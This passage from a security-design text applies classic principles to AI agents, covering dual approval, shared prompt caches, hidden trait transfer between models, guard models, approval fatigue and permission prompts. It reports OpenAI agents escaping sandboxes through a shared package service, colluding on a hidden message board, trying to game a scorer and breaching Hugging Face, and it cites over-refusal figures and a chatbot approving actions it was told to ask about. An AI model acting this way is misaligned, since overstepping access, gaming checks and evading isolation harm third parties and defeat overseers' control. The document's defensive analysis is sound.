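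Requiring a second approval also takes staff time. At the October 2026 meeting that MeriTalk covered, an official of US Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after staff cuts, and preferred restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. The two positions are compatible if the second approval applies only to actions that are both severe and hard to reverse, such as deleting backups, exporting weights or changing the agent's own policy. If people also had to review trivial actions, they would tire and start approving everything.

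Two approvers may each rely on the other. In 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues reported on a children's hospital that required a second nurse to check certain medicines. Of more than 3,500 doses requiring this check, the second nurse checked only about 1 percent independently. For most of the rest, the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the check, and the researchers found no clear reduction in errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly warned in 2004 that extra guards at nuclear sites may each leave the work to the others, and that every new guard is another possible insider threat.

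Giving the two people different jobs reduces this problem. Smith calls this *separation of duty*, in which different people perform different parts of a critical task. For a large payment, one employee could compare the invoice with the order while another confirms the account number with the supplier. Each is responsible for a particular fact, so one forged document is less likely to deceive both.

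In an emergency, waiting for a second key may do more harm than the action would. The designer can often avoid this conflict by requiring two keys to start something dangerous and only one to stop it. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the lights red. Similarly, an AI agent's operators can let any one of them suspend the agent but require two to agree before it resumes.

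Some emergencies require a dangerous action, such as deleting infected files before an attack spreads. A company can let one person act alone then, with access that expires within minutes, an immediate alert to colleagues and a review afterwards. It should not let the AI agent declare the emergency, because planted text could then trick it into bypassing the second approval. People also defer to machines under pressure. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, all 26 participants followed a robot when smoke filled a building, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier.

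A keyholder may also be unavailable. Accepting approval from any two of three people solves this, but it lets an attacker choose which two to deceive. If each person independently misses 5 percent of bad actions, at least two of the three will miss the same bad action 0.73 percent of the time, nearly three times the rate for two fixed approvers. Being able to act when somebody is ill may justify this higher rate, provided that the third person is as competent and as well protected as the other two.

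## Limiting what users and agents share

Two approvers can fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as one model or one misleading summary. Under *least common mechanism*, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimize such dependence, because a shared mechanism can leak information between users and has to satisfy all of them. They were especially wary of mechanisms with variables that several users' programs can change.

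For example, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to put a new function in a library rather than in the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system. All users would share a supervisor routine, but each user's program could treat a library routine as its own code. A user who distrusted the library routine could write a substitute or do without it, and so avoid harm from a mistake in it.

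A hundred people can run the same unchangeable library without learning anything about each other, so users don't each need a different program. But if the library keeps a counter that they can all read and change, one user can signal to another by changing it. The designer of an AI system should therefore look for *shared state*, meaning anything that one user's activity alters and another user can observe.

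### Caches that reveal other people's prompts

Before a language model answers, it converts the prompt into intermediate values. Many providers keep these values for a while so that the model can reuse them and begin its answer sooner if a later prompt starts with the same words. This is called *prompt caching*. When customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply indicates that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

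In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. To check for sharing between customers, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt matching its first 95 percent from an unrelated account and measured the time until the first piece of the reply. They compared 250 such times with 250 times for new prompts. Without a shared cache, the two sets should look alike. The researchers reported caching only if the difference between the sets was so large that it would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tests.

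The researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI did this for a model that turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached prompts only within a customer's organization. The timings also revealed part of the search model's design, which OpenAI had not made public. The model reused cached beginnings even when the endings differed, which is possible only if each word's values depend on just that word and the ones before it.

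After Gu and colleagues notified the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations. The test showed that a stranger could detect a match, but they must first guess how the prompt begins. That is feasible for a standard form with a few blanks and much harder for a private letter.

A separate cache for each user prevents this leak, but the provider must then process the same long instructions again for every user. A cache for each organization saves more work, but if a company's app serves thousands of people through one account, those people could use the app to test for each other's prompts. The app's designer can prevent this with little extra processing by putting the common instructions first, then a secret random tag for each person, then the private text. Since caches match only identical beginnings, people can share the cached instructions without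 being able to match each other's private text.

### Traits that pass between related models

Models can also share an ancestor, which can let one pass traits to another through data that nobody could spot them in by reading it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Students could also pick up a teacher's harmful tendencies.

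A short calculation explains why a common starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For some unrelated input, let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

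Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. The result covers one small step and does not predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps. If the models start from different weights, their outputs also differ for many other reasons, and the argument no longer applies.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. In one case with the model Qwen2.5-7B, students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of answers. When the teacher had instructions to admire him, the figure was about 78 percent. Qwen showed a larger effect than Google's Gemma, and Mistral's Ministral showed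 almost none. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name the teacher's animal. A simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish one set of trait-bearing number sequences from ordinary ones, so a filter that inspects the data may find nothing to remove.

Researchers disagree about what causes hidden traits to transfer between models and how widely this happens. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions an argument that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small added set of weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent between models with a common origin, but that recent work also found it between different models when the training prompts covered many subjects. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student acquired a judge model's hidden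 trait even though it trained on its own outputs and received only scores from the judge.

A company that trains one model on another's output should therefore test the teacher for unwanted traits as well as filter the data. Using a teacher from an unrelated model family probably reduces the risk, but it may rule out the cheapest teacher or the one best suited to the task.

### How isolated agents found each other at OpenAI

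The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to work alone, but they communicated through a shared service. They worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. Some tasks required software packages, so OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, and many agents used it with the same login.

OpenAI's technical report gives these dates, all in 2026:

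| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package service asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. |
| 26 June | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation obtain administrator rights over the service. |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation. The on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
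| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable. OpenAI rebuilds it, removes the shared login from new work and resumes cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt service and reach the internet again. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in public data and posts them on the board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
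| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert starts an investigation. OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and announces this. |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could post with only the access required to install packages, because the service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart.

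The evaluation asked agents to exploit known flaws in software. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents could not succeed honestly, so they looked for a way to deceive the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not implemented that check.

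The board let the agents divide the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that the rest could learn from the results. When one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face and another posted a working copy of the method, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Wijk and colleagues thought that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of these milestones alone. But on 9 July two agents had separately taken control of the machines hosting their sandboxes, so better separation between agents would not have prevented every escape.

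The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also used exposed accounts at other companies. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. It later removed Artifactory from the affected research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it.

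The service also connected agents that ran at different times. On 19 July, agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator rights. OpenAI had also trained the main model while the first message board existed, and its later review found that serious unauthorized communication between agents rose sharply over one of the training runs. Training rewarded agents that succeeded with the help of such communication, which made the behaviour more likely.

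OpenAI chose the scope of the outside investigation and could redact unpublished information. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Their scope excluded the events of May and OpenAI's response, so the evidence for those comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's report is not entirely flattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on it to show that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

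*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the channel between the agents to writable shared state. Making the service read-only for agents would have removed the easiest way to leave messages, but perhaps not every way. Some agents first noticed the others because the service's cache showed which packages those other agents had fetched. Requesting a package changed something that other agents could see, as happens with a shared prompt cache.

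A safer design copies a fixed set of packages into each sandbox before the task starts and provides no service to contact. This takes storage and regular updates, and an agent that needs an unforeseen package cannot continue. These agents began searching for other routes because their tasks were blocked, so the designer should also give the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck and end the task.

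### One model underneath many products

A foundation model is like the shared supervisor routine of 1975 in that many separate products depend on it. It has to satisfy users who want opposite things. A security tester wants a working demonstration of a software flaw, while a school wants the model to refuse such requests. The provider can offer settings, but both customers still depend on the same weights, which neither can inspect.

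People who rely on the same provider may also have no substitute when it changes or withdraws something. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat the main subliminal learning experiments on the original models because OpenAI no longer offered the training service those experiments had used.

A fault in a shared model affects all its users at about the same time. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. On 10 June that year, a routine operating system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network. ChatGPT and products built on OpenAI's models failed together, although their own software had not changed.

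*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that monoculture can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces and never breaks down. Their model has two firms that hire in random order from the same applicants.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose there are three applicants, one good and two bad. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the good one first 60 percent of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to rank that applicant second or third. The recruiters err independently. If the first firm misses the good applicant, the second recruiter has to choose between the good one and the remaining bad one, and gets this right 70 percent of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires the good applicant is therefore

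0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88%.

Now both firms buy the same algorithm, which ranks the good applicant first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and third 15 percent. The second firm simply takes the next name on the same list, so the chance that either firm hires the good applicant is

0.70 + 0.15 = 85%.

Each firm still has a reason to buy the algorithm. If its rival uses a recruiter, a firm has a 50.5 percent chance of getting the good applicant with the algorithm and a 44 percent chance without it. If its rival uses the algorithm, the chances are 42.5 and 40.5 percent. So both firms buy the algorithm, and each firm's chance falls from 44 to 42.5 percent. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove this loss, but when each firm chooses the better tool for itself, the two may not end up with the better combination.

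Applicants can suffer too, because the systems may all wrongly reject the same person. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom all systems fail by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants and their errors are independent, 0.1 percent of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 2 percent, the measure equals 20.

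In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. Sharing a model therefore does not always lead to identical failures, so a designer has to measure them in the finished products. In 2023, Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial systems for recognizing text, images and speech. They found that every system available for a task failed on some of the same inputs, and that the number of such inputs rarely fell as individual systems improved.

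How far this matters depends on how many providers customers actually use. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40 percent of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. With those shares, two dollars picked at random go to the same provider at least

0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² ≈ 28%

of the time. The estimate rests largely on a survey of about 500 US decision-makers, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. The figure also understates the sharing, since different providers may rent the same cloud computers or train on the same text.

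### When sharing is the safer choice

Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to minimize common mechanism, not to abolish it. A company that writes its own encryption code to avoid a popular library will probably make mistakes that the library's reviewers fixed years ago. Similarly, a hundred companies that monitor agents are likely to be better off sharing one small, proved monitor than each using one that nobody has examined.

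Widely used software is not always carefully examined, though. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that could expose a server's memory, including its secret keys. About half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. Much of the internet depended on the library, but only a handful of people maintained it. Companies then paid for more work on it, which improved security for everyone who used it.

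Repairs spread through shared components as quickly as faults do. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o without asking each customer to install anything. A provider can keep much of this advantage and limit the damage from a bad change by releasing it to a small group first. The security company CrowdStrike skipped this step when it sent a faulty update to its customers on 19 July 2024. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the fault had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. A staged release is harder to justify for urgent security repairs, because the remaining users stay exposed while the first group tests the change.

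Whether a shared component is worth the risk also depends on how much worse simultaneous failures are than separate ones. Suppose fifty hospitals each run their own system, and each system has a 2 percent chance of serious failure each year. On average, one hospital fails per year, and its neighbours can take its patients. A shared system with a 0.4 percent chance of failure reduces the average to 0.2 hospitals per year, but when it fails, all fifty stop at once and no neighbour can help. An individual hospital would reasonably choose the shared system, but a health authority might still pay some hospitals to keep a different one.

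### What separation costs

A designer can separate users at several levels, and each leaves something in common:

| Choice | What it separates | Main cost | What users still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cache for each user | Traces of other people's prompts | Repeated computing and slower replies | The model and its servers |
| A separate running copy of the model | Caches, queues and sudden surges in demand | Computers that stand idle when traffic is low | The weights and their flaws |
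| Single-use sandboxes | Anything left over from earlier tasks | Start-up time and lost work | Services that several sandboxes contact |
| A second provider | Outages and unwanted changes at the first | Testing everything twice | Errors from similar training, perhaps the same cloud |

Separate copies of a large model are expensive. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so its weights alone need about a terabyte of fast memory at one byte per parameter. A bank with steady traffic may be able to afford its own copy, but a small firm would pay for hardware that is mostly idle. Separate copies of the tools around the model, such as databases and package stores, cost far less. These tools are also where agents can write, so they are usually worth separating first.

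With single-use infrastructure, the system builds a new sandbox for each task and destroys it afterwards. This would remove leftover keys of the kind that agents found on 19 July, unless something copies them to permanent storage. It does not separate agents that run at the same time and contact the same service. It also removes notes that an agent legitimately needs later and evidence that investigators may want, so the designer has to decide what to save and store it where other agents cannot reach it.

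Agents that need to cooperate must have some channel between them, and OpenAI trains its models to use an official tool for exchanging information. The designer can specify who may send what to whom through such a tool and block other routes. As with the cooperating CaMeL agents, an agent should still treat messages from other agents as untrusted text.

A replaceable provider is closest to the 1975 advice about substitutes, but listing a second provider in a settings file is not enough. Models respond to the same instructions differently, so the company has to test its prompts, tools and limits on both. The second provider also needs access to some of the company's data. If the system switches automatically, an attacker might overload the first provider to force a switch to a model that is easier to deceive. The fallback should therefore have the same permissions as the first model, and often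 narrower ones.

An attack that works on one model may also work on a different one. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues searched for text that made openly published models comply with harmful requests, then tried it on commercial models they had not used in the search. The text worked in at most 88 percent of cases on GPT-3.5, 54 percent on GPT-4 and 2 percent on Claude 2. One possible reason for the difference is that the models used in the search had been trained partly on ChatGPT conversations. Before relying on a second model, a company can test it with attacks that succeeded against the first.

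The cheapest response to an outage is to stop work until the provider recovers, if the work can wait. A second provider is worth paying for where delay does harm. A company can also keep its own copy of an openly published model, which nobody can withdraw or change without the company's consent, but the company then has to find out about flaws and install the fixes itself.

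## Designing safeguards that people will keep using

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person to do something, such as approve an action, choose a setting or decide whether to trust an email. The principle of *psychological acceptability* requires an interface that is easy enough for routine use and matches people's own picture of what they want to protect. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that anyone who has to translate that picture into a very different language will make errors.

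A safeguard can meet one requirement and fail the other. An "allow everything" button is very easy to use, but most people want some protection. A form that lists every file an agent may open could match the user's wishes exactly, but they would probably stop filling it in within a week.

### Encrypted mail and Android permissions

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email that had an attractive interface by the standards of the time. Twelve experienced email users each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues. Only four signed and encrypted the message correctly. Three sent the itinerary unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically.

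Much of the trouble came from misunderstanding how the protection worked. PGP encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, which anyone may have, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. The program illustrated this with keys and padlocks, but people expect the same key to lock and unlock a door. Seven participants encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it.

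Whitten and Tygar pointed out that people sit down to send email, not to manage their security. They put off learning about security, and they may give up on it if it is too annoying.

Early versions of Android relied on users' attention. Before each installation, a screen listed what the app could access, and the user could cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported on an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions. Just 3 percent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

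Android later delayed many of these requests until an app first needs the access, which gives the user some idea of the reason. Most agents also request access when they first need it, but a phone app asks only a few times in total, while an agent may ask hundreds of times a day.

### What stands behind a permission prompt

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and tried out five commercial agents. They looked at how users express their wishes and at what the software does with them. These are the main kinds of interface:

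| What the user does | How it becomes a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses from fixed options, such as "always", "once" or "never" | Software applies the choice | The options may not include what the user wants |
| Fills in structured rules | Software applies them | The user has to learn the rule language |
| Writes ordinary sentences | Usually a model translates them | The model may misread them |
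| Labels data as public or private | Software tracks the labels | Users often can't label outside data or tools |
| Nothing | A model predicts the rules from the request | The user may never see the rules |

Users can't tell from the interface how well the system enforces a rule. The same typed sentence may be enforced by conventional software, a guard model, or code that a model has just written, or it may depend entirely on the agent complying. Twelve of the 21 systems enforced their rules predictably, three of them by asking the user. Twelve reduced the work of stating a policy, and eleven expressed policies in a formal language. No system did all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

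Zhang and colleagues apply psychological acceptability by having software learn the data-sharing policy, so users don't have to write it. This makes the protection easier to use, but a user who never sees the policy cannot tell whether it matches what she wants.

The commercial agents had a similar problem when Michael and Roesner tested them in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. Under "Needs approval" it sometimes approved an action itself, and in one test it created an email draft without asking. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, but its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

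A user who has chosen "Needs approval" reasonably believes that nothing will happen without her. An unrequested draft does little harm, but she can't tell which other actions the software will treat as approved. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handled this better by making automated review a visible setting that was off by default, although users could not set it separately for each tool. Companies change these products often, so a designer should repeat such tests on the current version.

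### One harmful request in 10,000

*Approval fatigue* means that people who see many requests stop examining them. Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The user then meets a harmful request about once every

10,000 / 200 = 50 days.

If she spends ten seconds on each request, she reads for 33 minutes a day, or almost 28 hours for every harmful request. By chance, more than a third of users would see no harmful requests in their first 50 days, so their experience would suggest that reading the requests is a waste of effort.

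Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's programming agent accept 93 percent of prompts, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97 percent. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, though, since a perfectly attentive user in the example above would approve 99.99 percent of requests.

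Planted requests are better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. A user who gets 200 permission prompts a day would reach 50 a quarter of the way through the day.

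The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people may well be more careful with their own files. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline, because the stakes were equally low at the start of a session. A separate caveat is that Anthropic published the result when it was about to replace most prompts with an automated check.

Many users respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts gave too little information for a sensible decision.

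*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A long run of approvals therefore may not show the trust that would justify widening an agent's permissions. Attackers can also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

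### Letting a model approve

Anthropic and OpenAI now each offer a guard model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's version first allows actions it treats as low-risk, such as reading files. A fast filter then checks the rest and blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check, which reasons before it answers, reviews what the filter blocked. The guard model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions.

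Adding the slower check interrupts people less but lets more unwanted actions through. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4 percent. If all 200 daily requests in the example went through the guard, the number wrongly stopped would fall from 17 a day to about one. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share of actions missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

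OpenAI's version reviews only actions that need to leave the agent's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

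The companies' own tests give these miss rates:

| Developer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with testers | 11% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic prompt injections meant to run code or steal data | 0.7% |

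The two developers used different cases, so the table can't be used to rank their products. The 17 percent figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. OpenAI's rate rises from 0.7 to 9.8 percent when destructive deletions and data tampering are counted as attacks, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not very serious. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of Anthropic's system on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which it missed most of the risky actions.

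Even so, these systems probably do better than a tired person. Given the same commands, the guard model in Anthropic's study blocked 89.0 percent and the human testers blocked 13.6 percent. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 percent, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the model missed. Anthropic concedes, however, that the switch is arguably a step backwards for somebody who carefully examines every action.

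False alarms will still outnumber real ones. At Anthropic's rates, a guard checking 10,000 actions, one of them harmful, would raise about 40 false alarms and catch the harmful action five times out of six. If every alarm went to the user, she would soon approve them by habit too. Both companies therefore send most refusals back to the agent, with the reason, so that it can try another way. Claude Code asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This limit matters because each retry gives the agent another chance to find an action that the guard wrongly allows.

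### When the user thinks in purposes

Suppose Alice asks an agent to free some space on her computer without deleting anything she needs for her tax return. The agent writes a short program and asks permission to run `python3 cleanup.py`. Alice knows what she wants to protect, but the prompt shows her only that command. To answer properly, she would have to open the program, work out which files it deletes, and check whether she needs any of them for her tax return.

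This is the translation that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, and making the prompt shorter or the button larger does not help. A prompt could describe the effects of the command instead:

| What Alice wants to know | What the command tells her | What a prompt could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Will I lose anything I need? | Nothing | It deletes 212 files, including 9 from "Tax 2025" |
| Can I get the files back? | Nothing | 203 go to the recycle bin, and 9 have no other copy |
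| Will anything leave my computer? | Nothing | The program has no network access |

Software can produce such a prompt by running the program on a temporary copy of the files, without a network connection, and listing what changed. If Alice agrees, the software should apply the recorded changes rather than run the program again, because the program might behave differently the second time. This does not work for emails and payments, because they take effect outside the computer. For those, the prompt should show the recipient and the content or amount.

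Even an accurate description of an agent's action may not be enough for a person to judge it. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information they need may lie outside the action. For example, a request to share a project folder with a contractor looks ordinary unless the approval prompt mentions that the agent copied a salary table into the folder an hour earlier. Labels that record where data came from could supply that fact.

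A guard model has to translate too, from the user's words to the command. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the shared history of those changes. The user asked for a clean-up but probably did not mean that. Anthropic tried changing the guard's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

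### Refusals and the tools people use instead

Permission prompts interrupt people who use agents. Everyone who uses a model also encounters refusals. Some are *over-refusals*, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

Measured rates of refusing harmless requests depend heavily on which requests are tested. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of them. In a larger test the following year, Justin Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Ordinary requests rarely sound so dangerous, and Anthropic's harm classifiers added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on everyday traffic.

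For someone who sends 30 requests a day, that increase would mean about one extra refusal every nine working days. But refusals are spread unevenly. An accountant may never get one, while a virologist or a security tester may get several in a morning because their ordinary work uses the same terms an attacker would. A designer should therefore measure over-refusal separately for each group of users, on their real tasks.

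Employees who dislike an approved tool can often open another one in a browser. In 2024, Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries and found that 78 percent of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. A 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that almost half of employees who used AI admitted to breaking company policy with it, such as by putting sensitive company information into public tools.

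These surveys show that unapproved use is common, but they do not show how much of it is a reaction to strict rules. Some employers had not provided any AI tool, and some employees may have preferred a product they knew from home. The evidence from programming agents is more direct. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustration with approvals leads people to switch to a mode without enforced limits or to write very broad exceptions. The company Gusto told Anthropic that it adopted automated approval because fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

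When employees move to an unapproved tool, the company can no longer enforce permissions, keep logs or control where its data goes. A slightly looser rule that people follow can therefore protect more than a strict one they avoid. The company should still block the few actions that could do grave damage, even if some staff complain. For other actions, it can explain each refusal, let people appeal to somebody who answers the same day, and give specialists a version of the tool that suits their work.

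### Asking less often

The most effective way to reduce permission prompts is to make more actions safe enough to run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox cut prompts by 84 percent in internal use. The sandbox has to limit both network connections, so that a deceived agent can't send out secrets it is able to read, and file access, so that the agent can't change system files and escape.

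Such a sandbox reduces the 200 daily requests in the example to 32. If the harmful request is still among them, the user still sees it about once in 50 days, but it is now one in 1,600 requests instead of one in 10,000. That makes careful reading more practical, though still dull. The remaining prompts should concern serious matters and look different from one another, so that a request to delete a backup does not resemble a request to install a font.

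Another remedy is to let the agent act and make its actions easy to reverse. Claude Code's automated mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. For actions that need the user's approval, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt show whether the user could recover from them.

Undo cannot make an exposed secret private again. Whitten and Tygar noted that if something is left unprotected even briefly, nobody can be sure that an attacker has not already read it. Undo also works only if somebody notices the mistake while the old version still exists, so the agent must not be able to delete that version the way the PocketOS agent deleted the company's backups. If another program automatically installs every changed file on a public website, the damage may happen before anyone reviews the change.

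A designer can also ask the user to approve a whole plan once. People do seem to read plans, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan is closer to the way users think, because it describes purposes and steps. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another way of writing the program, so the 39 percent does not measure how many dangers they catch.

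An approved plan protects the user only if something enforces it. CaMeL's interpreter can do this because the plan is a program. When the plan is written in English, a model has to judge whether each action is part of it. "Move the customer records to the new database" may or may not include deleting the old records, so the user should have to approve the deletion explicitly.

Decisions made in advance can also be worse than decisions made at the time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote policies beforehand with people who reviewed the agent's actions as it worked. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the reviewers did. Only 16 participants wrote policies, so the true difference could be from 10 to 40 points. The reviewers still approved 40 percent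 of the overreaching actions they saw.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently. The *Singapore Consensus* cites measurements by Anthropic in which they approved actions automatically more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. A designer can support this with a stop button that always works and a running list of what the agent has done, described in terms of the files, people and money affected. Interrupting is too slow for an action that takes effect at once and cannot be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that a company's customers depend on.

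## Estimating the cost of an attack and recording the ones that succeed

Guard models miss some harmful actions, and tired people miss many more. A designer who relies on either needs to know what resources an attacker would need to get past it and how soon somebody would notice a breach. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed these questions with *work factor* and *compromise recording*, the two principles they thought applied only imperfectly to computers.

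### The price of a four-letter password

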